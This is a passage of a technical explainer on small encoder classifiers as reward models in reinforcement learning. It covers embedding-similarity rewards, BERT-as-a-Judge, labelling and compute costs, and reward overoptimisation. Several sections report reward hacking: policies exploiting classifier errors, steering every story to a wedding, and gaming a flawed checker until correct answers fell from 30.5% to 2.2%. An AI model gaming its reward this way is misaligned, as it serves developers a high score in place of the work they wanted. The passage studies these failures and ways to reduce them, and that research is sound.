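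If all the vectors are scaled to length 1, the bracket equals v_answer · (v_reference − v_average). The policy therefore earns reward for matching the ways this reference differs from a typical explanation. The subtraction affects GRPO because the amount subtracted varies between answers, whereas subtracting a fixed number would have no effect.

Three more rewards gave up to one point each for choosing the right option, using the required layout and including some reasoning before the explanation. The factor of 4 stretches the similarity reward to a range of about 0 to 1 so that it counts about as much as each of the others. When all six answers in a group are correct and properly laid out, the other three rewards are the same for every answer, so only similarity separates them. When some are wrong, the lost point usually outweighs any difference in similarity.

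Pappone and colleagues replaced the similarity reward with ROUGE-L in one run and an LLM judge's score in another, keeping the other three rewards. Three language models then compared the explanations in pairs. The results are Elo ratings, where a lead of 100 points normally means winning about 64% of the time.

| Version of the policy | Elo rating | Accuracy on reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
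| GRPO with embedding similarity | 1554 | 58.1% |
| GRPO with embedding similarity and ROUGE-L | 1542 | not reported |
| GRPO with ROUGE-L | 1507 | 58.0% |
| After textbooks and direct training, before GRPO | 1485 | about 58% |
| GRPO with an LLM judge | 1481 | 58.0% |
| Original model | 1467 | 46.5% |

Embedding similarity produced the highest-rated model, but the fair comparison is with the model GRPO started from, which was rated 1485. Embedding similarity led to a rating 70 points higher, which means winning about 60% of comparisons under the usual Elo formula. ROUGE-L led to a rating 22 points higher, which means winning about 53%. The LLM judge's reward brought no improvement, even though language models also judged the result.

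The choice between these rewards had no effect on accuracy. The gain from 46.5% to about 58% came almost entirely from the earlier stages, and every GRPO run included the same reward for a correct answer. The similarity reward changed how the policy explained its answers, but only language models rated the explanations, not students or tutors. OnePix Academy, a company that provided the textbooks, commissioned the research to improve its products. Testing the explanations with its students would have been the obvious next step, since students may not learn from an explanation that reads well.

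### Was the scorer an encoder?

Pappone and colleagues call their scorer an encoder-only transformer with 600 million parameters and identify it as Qwen3-0.6B, but Qwen3 models are decoders. They don't say whether they used the ordinary language model or the embedding version, which is also a decoder. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Qwen team built its embedding models from Qwen3 models. The vector for a text comes from a marker token at the end, as is usual for a decoder.

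They may have used "encoder" loosely, to mean any model that turns text into a vector. Their result is still useful to a developer who wants a cheap, ready-made scorer, but it isn't direct evidence about BERT and similar models.

A true encoder would probably have worked about as well, though nobody has repeated the exam experiment with one. Zhang and colleagues report scores from a public multilingual test of embedding models, where Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B averages 64.3 over all tasks and multilingual-e5-large-instruct, an encoder of about the same size, averages 63.2. The encoder does slightly better on the tasks that measure how similar two texts are, scoring 76.8 against 76.2.

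### Why a ready-made measure worked on one task and failed on another

The two experiments are only partly comparable. ROUGE-L is the only measure they share, since the PrefBERT experiment didn't try embedding similarity and the exam experiment didn't try BERTScore. ROUGE-L had little effect on the 3-billion-parameter policy in human ratings, and a small positive effect on the exam policy in language-model ratings. The clear failures were in the 1.5-billion-parameter policies, and the exam experiment had no policy that small.

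The quality of the references is the best-supported explanation for the rest of the difference. Tutors wrote the exam explanations for students, while many of the references in the PrefBERT experiment were Reddit comments. Chang and colleagues tested this factor by changing only the references, and the training results ranged from no gain to a gain as large as the gain from a reward model. The pattern across datasets in the PrefBERT experiment also supports this explanation.

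The narrow task probably helped too. A cell biology question with one correct option has a limited number of good explanations, so a good one is likely to resemble the tutor's. A request for a customer-service strategy has far more good answers. Nobody has tested how much this matters, but a narrow task can't be essential, because BLEU and BERTScore worked for Chang and colleagues on general instructions.

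The extra rewards for a correct answer and the right layout may have protected the exam policy, since it couldn't score well by imitating a tutor's style while choosing the wrong option. In the PrefBERT experiment, by contrast, each measure was the whole reward. This explanation is plausible but untested, because every GRPO run on the exam questions used the extra rewards.

Pappone and colleagues also did not run a version without the baseline subtraction. They report that cosine similarities between explanations are generally high, which is a good reason to subtract a baseline, but plain cosine similarity might have trained an equally good policy. A developer copying the method could test this with one extra run.

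Embedding similarity has a weakness that neither good references nor the subtraction removes. "The scan shows a fracture" and "the scan shows no fracture" are about the same thing and are likely to have similar vectors. *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (2026), which trains models to give short answers to questions about images, combines three ready-made checks to deal with this:

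S = α · similarity + (1 − α) · [ β · consistency + (1 − β) · entity overlap ]

The similarity term comes from SentenceBERT, a version of BERT adapted to produce one vector per text. A model trained on entailment checks whether the answer and the reference support or contradict each other. The last term measures how many names and other entities they share. α and β divide the weight among the terms. The reward is +1 if S exceeds a threshold and −1 otherwise.

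The threshold limits how closely the policy is pushed to match the reference. Once every answer in a GRPO group passes, all the advantages are zero and the policy gains nothing by copying the reference more closely. The advantages are also zero when every answer fails, so a threshold set too high would prevent the policy from starting to learn. A reward based only on whether the answer agrees with the reference, such as one from the trained encoder BERT-as-a-Judge, also leaves the policy free to use different wording.

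A developer can check for weak references before training by having people compare the untrained policy's answers with the references on about a hundred prompts, without knowing which is which. If they usually prefer the references, a ready-made similarity measure is worth trying. If they usually prefer the policy's answers, training it to resemble the references will probably make it worse, and the developer needs better references or an encoder trained on ratings.

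## What it costs to train and run a custom classifier

A developer who trains a custom classifier pays for labels, for training the classifier on them, and for scoring every text the policy writes during reinforcement learning. Labels written by people usually cost far more than training and scoring combined. A large language model can write the labels for a tenth of the price or less, but the classifier then learns that model's mistakes.

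### BERT-as-a-Judge

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent encoder with well-documented costs. The encoder decides whether an answer is correct by comparing it with a reference answer. It is meant to replace rules that look for a phrase such as "Final answer:" and check what follows. Those rules mark a correct answer wrong if the model ignores the format, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 ignored it in over 60% of its answers to mathematics questions.

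The researchers had 36 language models answer questions from 15 public tests. Seven of the tests came with training questions, which yielded about a million answers. Nemotron-Super-v1.5, a large language model, labelled each answer correct or incorrect, given the question and a reference answer. To check the labels, eleven people labelled 3,212 answers themselves and agreed with Nemotron on 97.5%. Of the 80 disagreements, a third concerned ambiguous answers, and people had misread the answer about as often as Nemotron had.

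The encoder was EuroBERT, with 210 million parameters. One pass over the million labels took about 20 GPU hours, or two and a half hours on eight GPUs. The table gives EuroBERT's accuracy against Nemotron's labels, averaged within each kind of test.

| Accuracy (%) | Multiple choice | Answers found in a passage | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-as-a-Judge, 210M | 97.7 | 89.2 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3 14B as an LLM judge | 98.0 | 84.5 | 94.9 |
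| Gemma 3 12B as an LLM judge | 97.4 | 88.3 | 94.5 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, fine-tuned on the same data | 92.6 | 88.8 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B as an LLM judge | 55.3 | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| Format rules | 88.8 | 73.0 | 87.3 |
| BLEURT-large, a ready-made encoder | 41.5 | 34.7 | 49.9 |

The encoder roughly matched LLM judges up to 70 times its size. Training on Nemotron's labels gave it an advantage over the two larger judges, which weren't trained on them, so its 0.9-point lead over Gemma on passages may only reflect Nemotron's labeling patterns. Its accuracy would also be a little lower against human labels. If its errors and Nemotron's are independent, its accuracy in mathematics would fall from 93.9% to about 91.7%.

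The fine-tuned Qwen model is a fairer comparison because it was trained on the same labels. The encoder beat it on 12 of the 15 tests and lost on CoQA, DROP and ASDiv, none of which were sources of training data. Both models used the same training compute, so Qwen, a decoder three times as large, was presumably trained on about a third as many examples. It might have done better with equal data.

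BLEURT, an encoder that other researchers had trained to score text against a reference, did worse than guessing at judging whether answers were correct. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as "correct", and BLEURT probably scored almost every answer lower than that. On one test, ARC-Easy, the language models answered 84.9% of the questions correctly and BLEURT's accuracy was 15.1%, exactly the share of wrong answers. GRPO compares scores within a group and has no such cut-off, so BLEURT might still be usable as a reward if it ranks answers well, but the experiment didn't test that.

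The paper also didn't test BERT-as-a-Judge as a reward. The Hugging Face model card, *BERTJudge*, likewise describes it as an evaluation tool, and no published work appears to have trained a policy on its scores. Such training would push the policy towards whatever wrong answers the encoder accepts, and a test on finished answers from other models can't show how many such answers there are.

The closest later work, *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), uses a decoder. It left a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on the model's internal vectors, using labels from GPT-4o, to judge whether a response meets one criterion from a list. Used as a GRPO reward, the classifier raised the policy's score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643. With an 8-billion-parameter judge that generates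 its verdicts, the policy reached 0.594 and judging took 10.7 times as long. A fast classifier can therefore work as a reward for checking responses against criteria, although nobody has shown this with BERT-as-a-Judge itself.

### The price of a label

The cost of a human label depends mostly on how long it takes to make. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, paid $416 for labels on 5,000 German TikTok comments, or 8.3 cents per comment. Six people judged whether each comment was hostile to immigrants. They spent about 26 hours, at roughly 11 seconds per judgement, so an hour of labelling cost $16, including the platform's fee. At that rate, a two-minute judgement costs 53 cents.

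Comparing two long answers takes more time than judging a comment of 14 words. Liu and colleagues estimate that each pair people labelled for the Skywork reward models cost 10 to 70 cents and took between ten seconds and five minutes. Other estimates are higher. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) uses 50 cents to $1 per example, and Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, use $1.30 per preference pair, a figure based on a 2022 project. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives $2 to $5 per comparison and recommends three annotators for each pair.

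The next table estimates the cost of the labels for the classifiers in earlier sections. For single texts, it uses Hakimi and colleagues' rates of 8.3 cents per label for a person and 0.1 cents for GPT-5.2. For comparisons, it uses Liu and colleagues' range of 10 to 70 cents per label for a person, and about 1 cent for a language model, which is what Banerjee and colleagues spent to generate and label a pair.

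| Reward model | Labels | Who supplied them | Price from people | Price from a large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful fiction | 5,000 choices among four texts | Hired workers | $500–3,500 | $50 |
| Social norms, comic | 1,387 sentences | The comic itself | $115 | $1.40 |
| Social norms, *Plotto* and science fiction | 1,700 sentences | Hired workers | $141 | $1.70 |
| Six-task toxicity BERT | 1.4 million comments | Existing dataset | $117,000 | $1,400 |
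| Pan's ModernBERT specialists | 279,000 pairs | Existing datasets | $28,000–195,000 | $2,800 |
| PrefBERT | 19,000 ratings | Existing datasets | $1,600 | $19 |
| BERT-as-a-Judge | 1 million answers | A large model | $83,000 | $1,000 |

The prices in the last two rows are probably too low, because full answers take longer to read than TikTok comments. The prices also cover only one label per item, so using several annotators per item would multiply the cost.

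For a narrow trait such as cheerfulness or good manners, even human labels cost only about as much as a laptop, though the time they take may matter more. Liu and colleagues' team of fewer than 20 annotators labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, and at that pace 5,000 comparisons take about two weeks. For general preferences, human labels cost so much that most developers of small encoders will reuse public data.

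### What machine-made labels save, and the errors they pass on

Hakimi and colleagues compared human and machine labels on the same task. GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 comments in their collection for $28. They trained four encoders on 24,774 of those labels and, separately, on 3,800 human labels that cost $316. They scored the encoders on human-labelled comments using macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for false alarms and misses in each class.

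Three of the four encoders did better with GPT-5.2's labels than with human labels. ModernGBERT, a German relative of ModernBERT, scored 0.771 with GPT-5.2's labels and 0.726 with human labels. Only german-bert did better with human labels, scoring 0.740 instead of 0.718. With 3,800 labels from each source, GPT-5.2's were still about as good as the human labels or slightly better, so quantity doesn't fully explain the results.

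GPT-5.2 did best when the prompt asked separately whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed them negatively. When a single question covered both, the model tended to flag any negative comment that used immigration-related words.

Even with the better prompt, GPT-5.2 made systematic errors. People confirmed only 61% of the comments it had marked as hostile. It flagged comments about border control 49 percentage points more often than people did. This had little effect on overall accuracy because few comments were about that subject. It could do more damage in a reward model, since a policy can learn to avoid a subject just as it learns to avoid identity terms that a toxicity classifier wrongly flags.

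Encoders trained on the machine labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Between 11% and 30% of their errors had a confidence above 90%, compared with 2% to 14% for encoders trained on human labels. If the reward is the classifier's probability, a confident false alarm penalizes the policy more than an uncertain one. Confident errors are also harder to find, because a developer who sends only uncertain cases to a person will miss them.

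Buying more labels from the same model doesn't correct a bias they all share, whereas scattered human errors partly cancel out. Banerjee and colleagues found a related limit when they trained language models on preference pairs with DPO. Machine-made pairs brought most of their benefit within the first few hundred dollars, and then the gains stopped. Human-labelled pairs did little at that budget, but at $13,000 they overtook the machine-made pairs on helpfulness for two of three models. They didn't overtake them on summaries for any model. This is indirect evidence about classifiers, because the study used an LLM judge to score the trained models and involved no reward model.

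With a small budget, it is sensible to have a large model label the training data and pay people to label the test data. Hakimi and colleagues used 4,350 of the 8,150 human judgements on test comments, which cost about $220 at the average price. That is nearly eight times the cost of labelling the whole collection with GPT-5.2, but without those judgements nobody would have found the problem with border control.

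### Training the encoder

Training costs little by comparison. *Balancing the Budget* gives a rental price of $1.75 an hour for an L40S, a mid-range data-centre GPU. BERT-as-a-Judge took 20 hours to train on a different GPU, which would cost $35 at that price. Training on 100,000 labels instead of a million took 2 hours and gave about the same accuracy on multiple-choice and mathematics answers. Only accuracy on questions about passages improved noticeably with more data.

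Larger models are cheap to adapt too. *Balancing the Budget* reports that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama on 10,000 examples takes about an hour. This costs about $1.75, or $0.000175 per example (the paper gives $0.00001 because of a division error), about a sixth of the price of the cheapest machine-made label. Developers will rarely get the settings right the first time, but ten training runs of BERT-as-a-Judge would cost only $350.

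### Scoring during reinforcement learning

The saving that people usually expect from a small encoder is in the scoring. A common estimate of the work a transformer does to read a text is

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Scoring two million texts of 128 tokens each (256 million tokens in total) takes about 5.6 × 10¹⁶ operations with a 110-million-parameter encoder. A 7-billion-parameter reward model takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁸, or 64 times as many. On a GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second, the encoder finishes in about 9 minutes and the reward model in about 10 hours.

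But training the policy also takes computation on the same texts. *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps: the policy generates the responses, a frozen copy of the starting model processes them for the KL penalty, and the policy then makes a forward and a backward pass to update its weights. A backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass. The calculation below is for a policy with 7 billion parameters and ignores the prompts.

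| Step | Operations (× 10¹⁸) |
|---|---|
| Generating the texts | 3.6 |
| Reading them with the starting model | 3.6 |
| Updating the policy | 10.8 |
| Scoring with a 7B reward model | 3.6 |
| Scoring with a 110M encoder | 0.06 |

The policy's own steps take five times as many operations as the large reward model, so replacing that reward model with the encoder lowers the total by only about a sixth, from 21.5 to 18.0. PPO with a learned value function the same size as the policy adds 14.4 to both totals, which reduces the saving to a tenth. Dropping the KL penalty instead, as some GRPO users do, raises the saving to a fifth.

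The saving in time is probably smaller still. A reward model processes all the tokens of a text at once, but a policy has to generate them one after another, which leaves much of the GPU idle. Wang and colleagues report that generation takes more than 68.4% of the time in this kind of training. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reason, generation took 373 of the 462 seconds in a typical step. In an earlier stage of that project, computing the rewards took 11 seconds over 150 steps, so computing them faster would have saved almost no time.

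Cost is also a weak reason to choose an encoder over a small decoder. In the calculation above, using a 0.6-billion-parameter reward model, such as the smallest Skywork, would add only 1.4% to the encoder's total. *UltraBERT-JEV* (2026) compared a 380-million-parameter encoder with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 decoder at choosing among options. The encoder was more accurate and took 29 milliseconds per decision against the decoder's 68, but it used more peak memory, 2.8 GiB against 2.2. A developer short of GPU memory therefore has reason to measure peak use before choosing an encoder to save memory.

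### Where the encoder saves more

An LLM judge takes more computation if it writes out its reasoning. If a 7-billion-parameter judge writes 300 tokens about each 128-token response, scoring takes 3.3 times as many operations as it would without the reasoning. Replacing that judge with an encoder saves 40% of the total operations, and replacing a 70-billion-parameter judge saves 87%.

Judging responses can take up a large share of training time. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025), an LLM judge that checked responses against several criteria took about 60 of the 115 seconds in each training step. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), training runs lasted 26 hours, and most of that time was spent calling a judge separately for each criterion.

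Developers can reduce judging time without using an encoder. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* reports that a lighter judge cut judging from 60 seconds to 18, with a slight loss in quality, and notes that judging can overlap with the generation of the next responses. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that written reasoning didn't make LLM judges more accurate at comparing answers with a reference, so on that task a developer can ask for only the verdict.

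How much a custom encoder saves depends on the model it replaces. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of grading medical answers against a list of criteria. Grading 1,000 answers cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $0.08 with GPT oss 20B. Grading the 96,000 responses of a training run would therefore cost about $12,800 with Claude and $43 with Gemma. An encoder that replaced Claude could save thousands of dollars per run, but one that replaced Gemma would save less per run than it costs to label the encoder's test set. BERT-as-a-Judge takes about 0.2 seconds per answer on a laptop processor, so it could score 96,000 answers in a little over five hours without a GPU. However, its task is simpler, because it checks each answer against one reference answer, while the medical judges checked about a dozen criteria.

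A small encoder saves a larger share of the compute when no policy is being trained. Best-of-n has no update and no KL penalty, so a 7-billion-parameter reward model performs about half of all the operations, and the encoder saves nearly all of that half. Filtering existing texts requires no generation either, so the scorer performs all the operations and the encoder reduces the total by the full factor of 64. A developer with a billion documents to sort therefore has a much better reason to train a small encoder than one with two million responses to score.

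### Upkeep

Labels gathered at the start may become unrepresentative as the policy's writing changes. In the 2019 experiments, collecting new labels during training helped with summaries but made no difference for cheerful fiction.

Two tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that a classifier handles answers from a new model better than answers in a new format. In one, they removed all the answers by certain language models from the training data. Accuracy on those models' answers usually fell by less than a point, although for one small model it fell by 3 points on questions about passages. In the other, they trained the encoder on answers that ended with "Final answer:" and tested it on answers in any format. On questions about passages, it was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 91.6% for an encoder trained on free-form answers. Reinforcement learning can easily change the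 format of a policy's answers, and training the classifier on varied formats from the start is cheaper than relabelling later.

Plesner and colleagues note that their tests can't detect such drift because they compared judges on a fixed set of responses, so a developer has to pay for new human labels during the run. At 8.3 cents each, 400 labels cost $33. If each label takes two minutes, the 400 cost $213, and checking at ten points in the run costs about $2,100, which is more than everything else in a small project. If a check fails, fixing the classifier costs much less. A large model can label 10,000 new short outputs for about $10, and retraining takes a few GPU hours.

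Moving to a new kind of text can require new human labels, which Peng and colleagues had to collect for ROCstories. If a model does the labelling, it can also change between rounds, as Perspective did. Banerjee and colleagues used only models with open weights partly for this reason. A developer who expects to relabel can do the same, and save the prompt along with the weights.

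## How accurate a small reward model must be, and how hard it can be optimised

A classifier can do almost perfectly on a test and still ruin a policy. Suppose a policy writes ordinary text with probability 0.8999, which the classifier scores 0; good text with probability 0.1, which it scores 2; and bad text with probability 0.0001, which it mistakenly scores 6.

The classifier would correctly rank 99.9% of pairs of texts of different kinds sampled from this policy. A test on 1,000 such pairs would find about one mistake, which most people would ignore. But the best policy multiplies each text's probability by exp(score/β), which is very large for the fooling text when β is small.

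| | Starting model | β = 1 | β = 0.7 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 90% | 54% | 28% | 4% |
| Good text | 10% | 44% | 55% | 24% |
| Text that fools the classifier | 0.01% | 2% | 17% | 72% |
| Average score | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 4.8 |

The average score rises across the whole table, but the share of good text peaks at about 55% near β = 0.7 and then falls as text that fools the reward model replaces it.

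Best-of-16 would be much safer here. It can return the fooling text only if that text is among the 16 samples, which happens for 0.16% of prompts, and it returns good text 81% of the time. Reinforcement learning can make a rare text more common once the policy has sampled it.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) analyses a similar model with two flawed rewards. The first overvalues outputs that are poor and initially rare. As optimisation against it gets stronger, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then drops to 0.40. The second overvalues an output that is already common, and the true reward falls from the start. The largest error is 0.9 in both cases, so its size doesn't predict how the true reward will change. A test on the policy's own outputs would easily catch the error on the common output but could miss the errors on rare ones.

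### Larger reward models hold out longer

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall with real language models. Human labels at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They held out a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each small model and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold score.

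If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · log d)

The constant a describes the early improvement, and b describes how strongly further optimisation counteracts it. With best-of-n, the score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at four times the peak's KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

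Larger reward models had a smaller b. In reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same at every size, so a small reward model helped about as much at first, but its benefit ran out sooner. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy reached its highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one. This is mildly encouraging for anyone pairing a small encoder with a large policy, but only two policy sizes were tested, and the reward models were all decoders. The setup also leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want, so it probably understates over-optimisation.

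*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that the overoptimisation formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

How far a policy can safely drift also depends on the number of labels. Aouad and colleagues prove a limit for a simplified setting in which the true quality of responses follows a bell curve:

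gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here σ is the spread of quality, K is the KL divergence that training allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise the limit. If every possible response suits the prompt (p = 1), 5,000 comparisons justify a KL divergence of about 9 and 500,000 justify about 14, so a hundred times as many labels adds only about 5.

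The tests used reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge. From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of log M, as the theory predicts. The tests used best-of-n and a mathematical reweighting of sampled responses, without training a policy, so the formula is more useful for showing the trend than for setting K.

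### When the most accurate reward model wasn't the best

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used copies of Longformer, an encoder for long texts, as reward models to judge whether answers to factual questions were relevant, factual and complete. They stopped the encoders' training at different points to get reward models with accuracies from 49% to 69% on relevance, 64% to 77% on factuality and 44% to 70% on completeness. They then trained T5 language models of three sizes on these rewards with PPO, and scored the results with three separate reward models.

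On all three tasks, the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models. Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate ones led the policies to overfit.

The evidence for a general rule is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Chen and colleagues compared top-performing runs, and each task has only one most accurate reward model but many moderately accurate ones, so random differences between runs would often put a moderately accurate one first. The judges were also only about as accurate as the best reward models, at 70% to 78%, and no people checked the answers. The experiment does show that a few extra points of test accuracy don't guarantee a better policy.

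Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer an explanation based on reward variance, which measures how far apart a reward model's scores are for responses the policy is likely to write. The argument has five steps:

1. Reinforcement learning works from differences in reward. If every likely response to a prompt gets nearly the same score, the policy has almost nothing to learn from.
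2. For language models, low variance therefore means a small gradient, the quantity that tells training how to change the weights. Razin and colleagues prove that the gradient also can't grow quickly from such a start.
3. The time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as variance^(−1/3). Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold.
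4. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 rank three responses just as well as 0, 0.5 and 1, but have far less variance. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore teach extremely slowly.
5. Variance also depends on which responses the policy tends to write, so a reward model that works well for one policy may work badly for another.

To test this, they put all the rewards on a common scale, then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on several reward models, treating a larger reward model's scores as the true reward.

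| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mix | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| The truth itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

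The squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models. For the first couple of passes over the data, training on an imperfect reward model worked better than training on the true reward. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.40 with accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy predicted this gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of models, including one that the researchers built to be accurate but slow to raise the true reward.

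Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With imperfect rewards, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's score the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise to match. Best-of-n uses only the order in which the reward model ranks responses, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

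Variance in reward scores can explain only part of Chen and colleagues' result. Their best reward models gave more varied scores than the most accurate ones on relevance and completeness, but less varied scores on factuality.

A developer can easily check a small classifier's variance by scoring about ten responses to each of a few hundred prompts, which requires no labels. If the classifier gives nearly all of the responses a probability of 0.99, using its log odds instead will spread the scores out, as GRPO's rescaling does. But larger gaps between scores also increase the reward the policy can gain by exploiting the classifier's mistakes.

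The table also supports testing a classifier on the policy's own outputs. The reward model that was 76.2% accurate on other models' responses was only 58.7% accurate on the policy's. Razin and colleagues found that policies learned poorly from reward models with this pattern and tended to exploit them.

### Every story ends at a wedding

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 LessWrong post from Conjecture, reports second-hand that researchers at OpenAI accidentally optimised a GPT model too hard against a classifier for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the model steered the story to a wedding party. The transition was usually plausible, but at least once the model ended the story, inserted a section break and began a new one about a wedding.

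This is an anecdote, not a measured result. The post includes a correction because its author had wrongly believed that another OpenAI model got its habits from human feedback. The wedding story is still plausible, because if the classifier was slightly more confident about weddings than about other happy events, a wedding would have been the highest-scoring ending for any story.

The 2019 policy trained without a KL penalty wrote obvious gibberish, but each wedding story could pass as normal, cheerful writing. A developer would notice the problem only by comparing the answers to many different prompts.

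A 2024 study found that a small hate-speech classifier gave high rewards to texts that didn't have the intended effect, and that a larger safety model reduced the problem.

### A stronger KL penalty or an earlier stop

Raising β is the simplest remedy. In the opening example, raising it from 0.5 to 1 cuts the text that fools the reward model from 72% to 2%, but leaves more than half of the output ordinary.

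Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, measured the effect of a KL penalty on a policy trained with a 44-million-parameter reward model, which is smaller than BERT. They mislabelled a quarter of the reward model's training pairs to imitate human disagreement. A KL penalty of 0.2 was enough to stop over-optimisation, but the policy's final gold score was clearly lower than it could have been.

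Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. The gold score levelled off sooner, but at any given KL divergence it was no higher than without the penalty. The penalty did raise the small reward model's score at a given divergence, so it made training look more successful than it was. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Stopping training early requires no change to the reward, but the developer has to know when to stop. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a policy on medical questions, rewarding it for meeting a list of criteria. On a separate, harder test, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score measured by the training reward kept rising, reaching 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The training reward did not show when the gold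 score began to fall in either case.

Damage can also come quickly. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) used GRPO to train a policy against a flawed checker that accepted or rejected each answer, with only 320 sampled responses per run. The checker's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. This was an extreme case, because over half of the starting model's answers already exploited the flaw. Still, it suggests first checking the policy after a few hundred responses instead of waiting for the end of the run.

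### Several reward models at once

Several classifiers are harder for a policy to exploit than one. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and tried combining their scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus λ times the variance.

Suppose three classifiers each give a good text a score of 2, but give a bad text that fools one of them scores of 6, 1 and 2. The bad text ranks higher if we use the mean, which is 3, but lower if we use the minimum, which is 1. The third method subtracts λ times the variance from the mean. The bad text's scores have a variance of 4.7, so with λ at 0.5 it gets 0.7 and ranks below the good text, which still gets 2.

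With the 44-million-parameter reward models and best-of-n, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single model when the labels were clean, and by about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. These gains are for n = 12,500, far more samples than anyone would generate for a user. With PPO, using the ensemble's minimum score or penalising variance among its scores stopped over-optimisation with a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single model needed, without noticeably reducing quality. An ensemble of four or five models was enough.

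Using an ensemble of five 110-million-parameter encoders instead of one would add only about 1% to the computation of training a 7-billion-parameter policy. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the computation further by putting three scoring heads on one reward model, and reports about the same gold score as with three separate models. However, its gold model was a larger member of the same model family, so mistakes common to the family wouldn't have shown up.

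Shared mistakes are the main weakness of ensembles. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five copies of the language model T5 that differed only in their random seeds, and made five reward models from each. For each task and model size, the 25 reward models had nearly the same test accuracy. The smallest, with 220 million parameters, averaged 65.8% on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. But when two of these, built from different copies of T5, each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time.

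Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining worked better than ensembles that shared it, and both beat single models, but neither eliminated reward hacking. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for helpfulness overused stock formats, because every model in the ensemble rewarded these habits. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives the mathematical reason. As an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel, but the policy approaches the optimum for the models' average reward, which includes any bias they share.

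A developer can get reward models with different pretraining, without having to pretrain any, by fine-tuning BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and ModernBERT on the same labels. This won't remove a bias in the labels, such as harmless dialect being marked as toxic.

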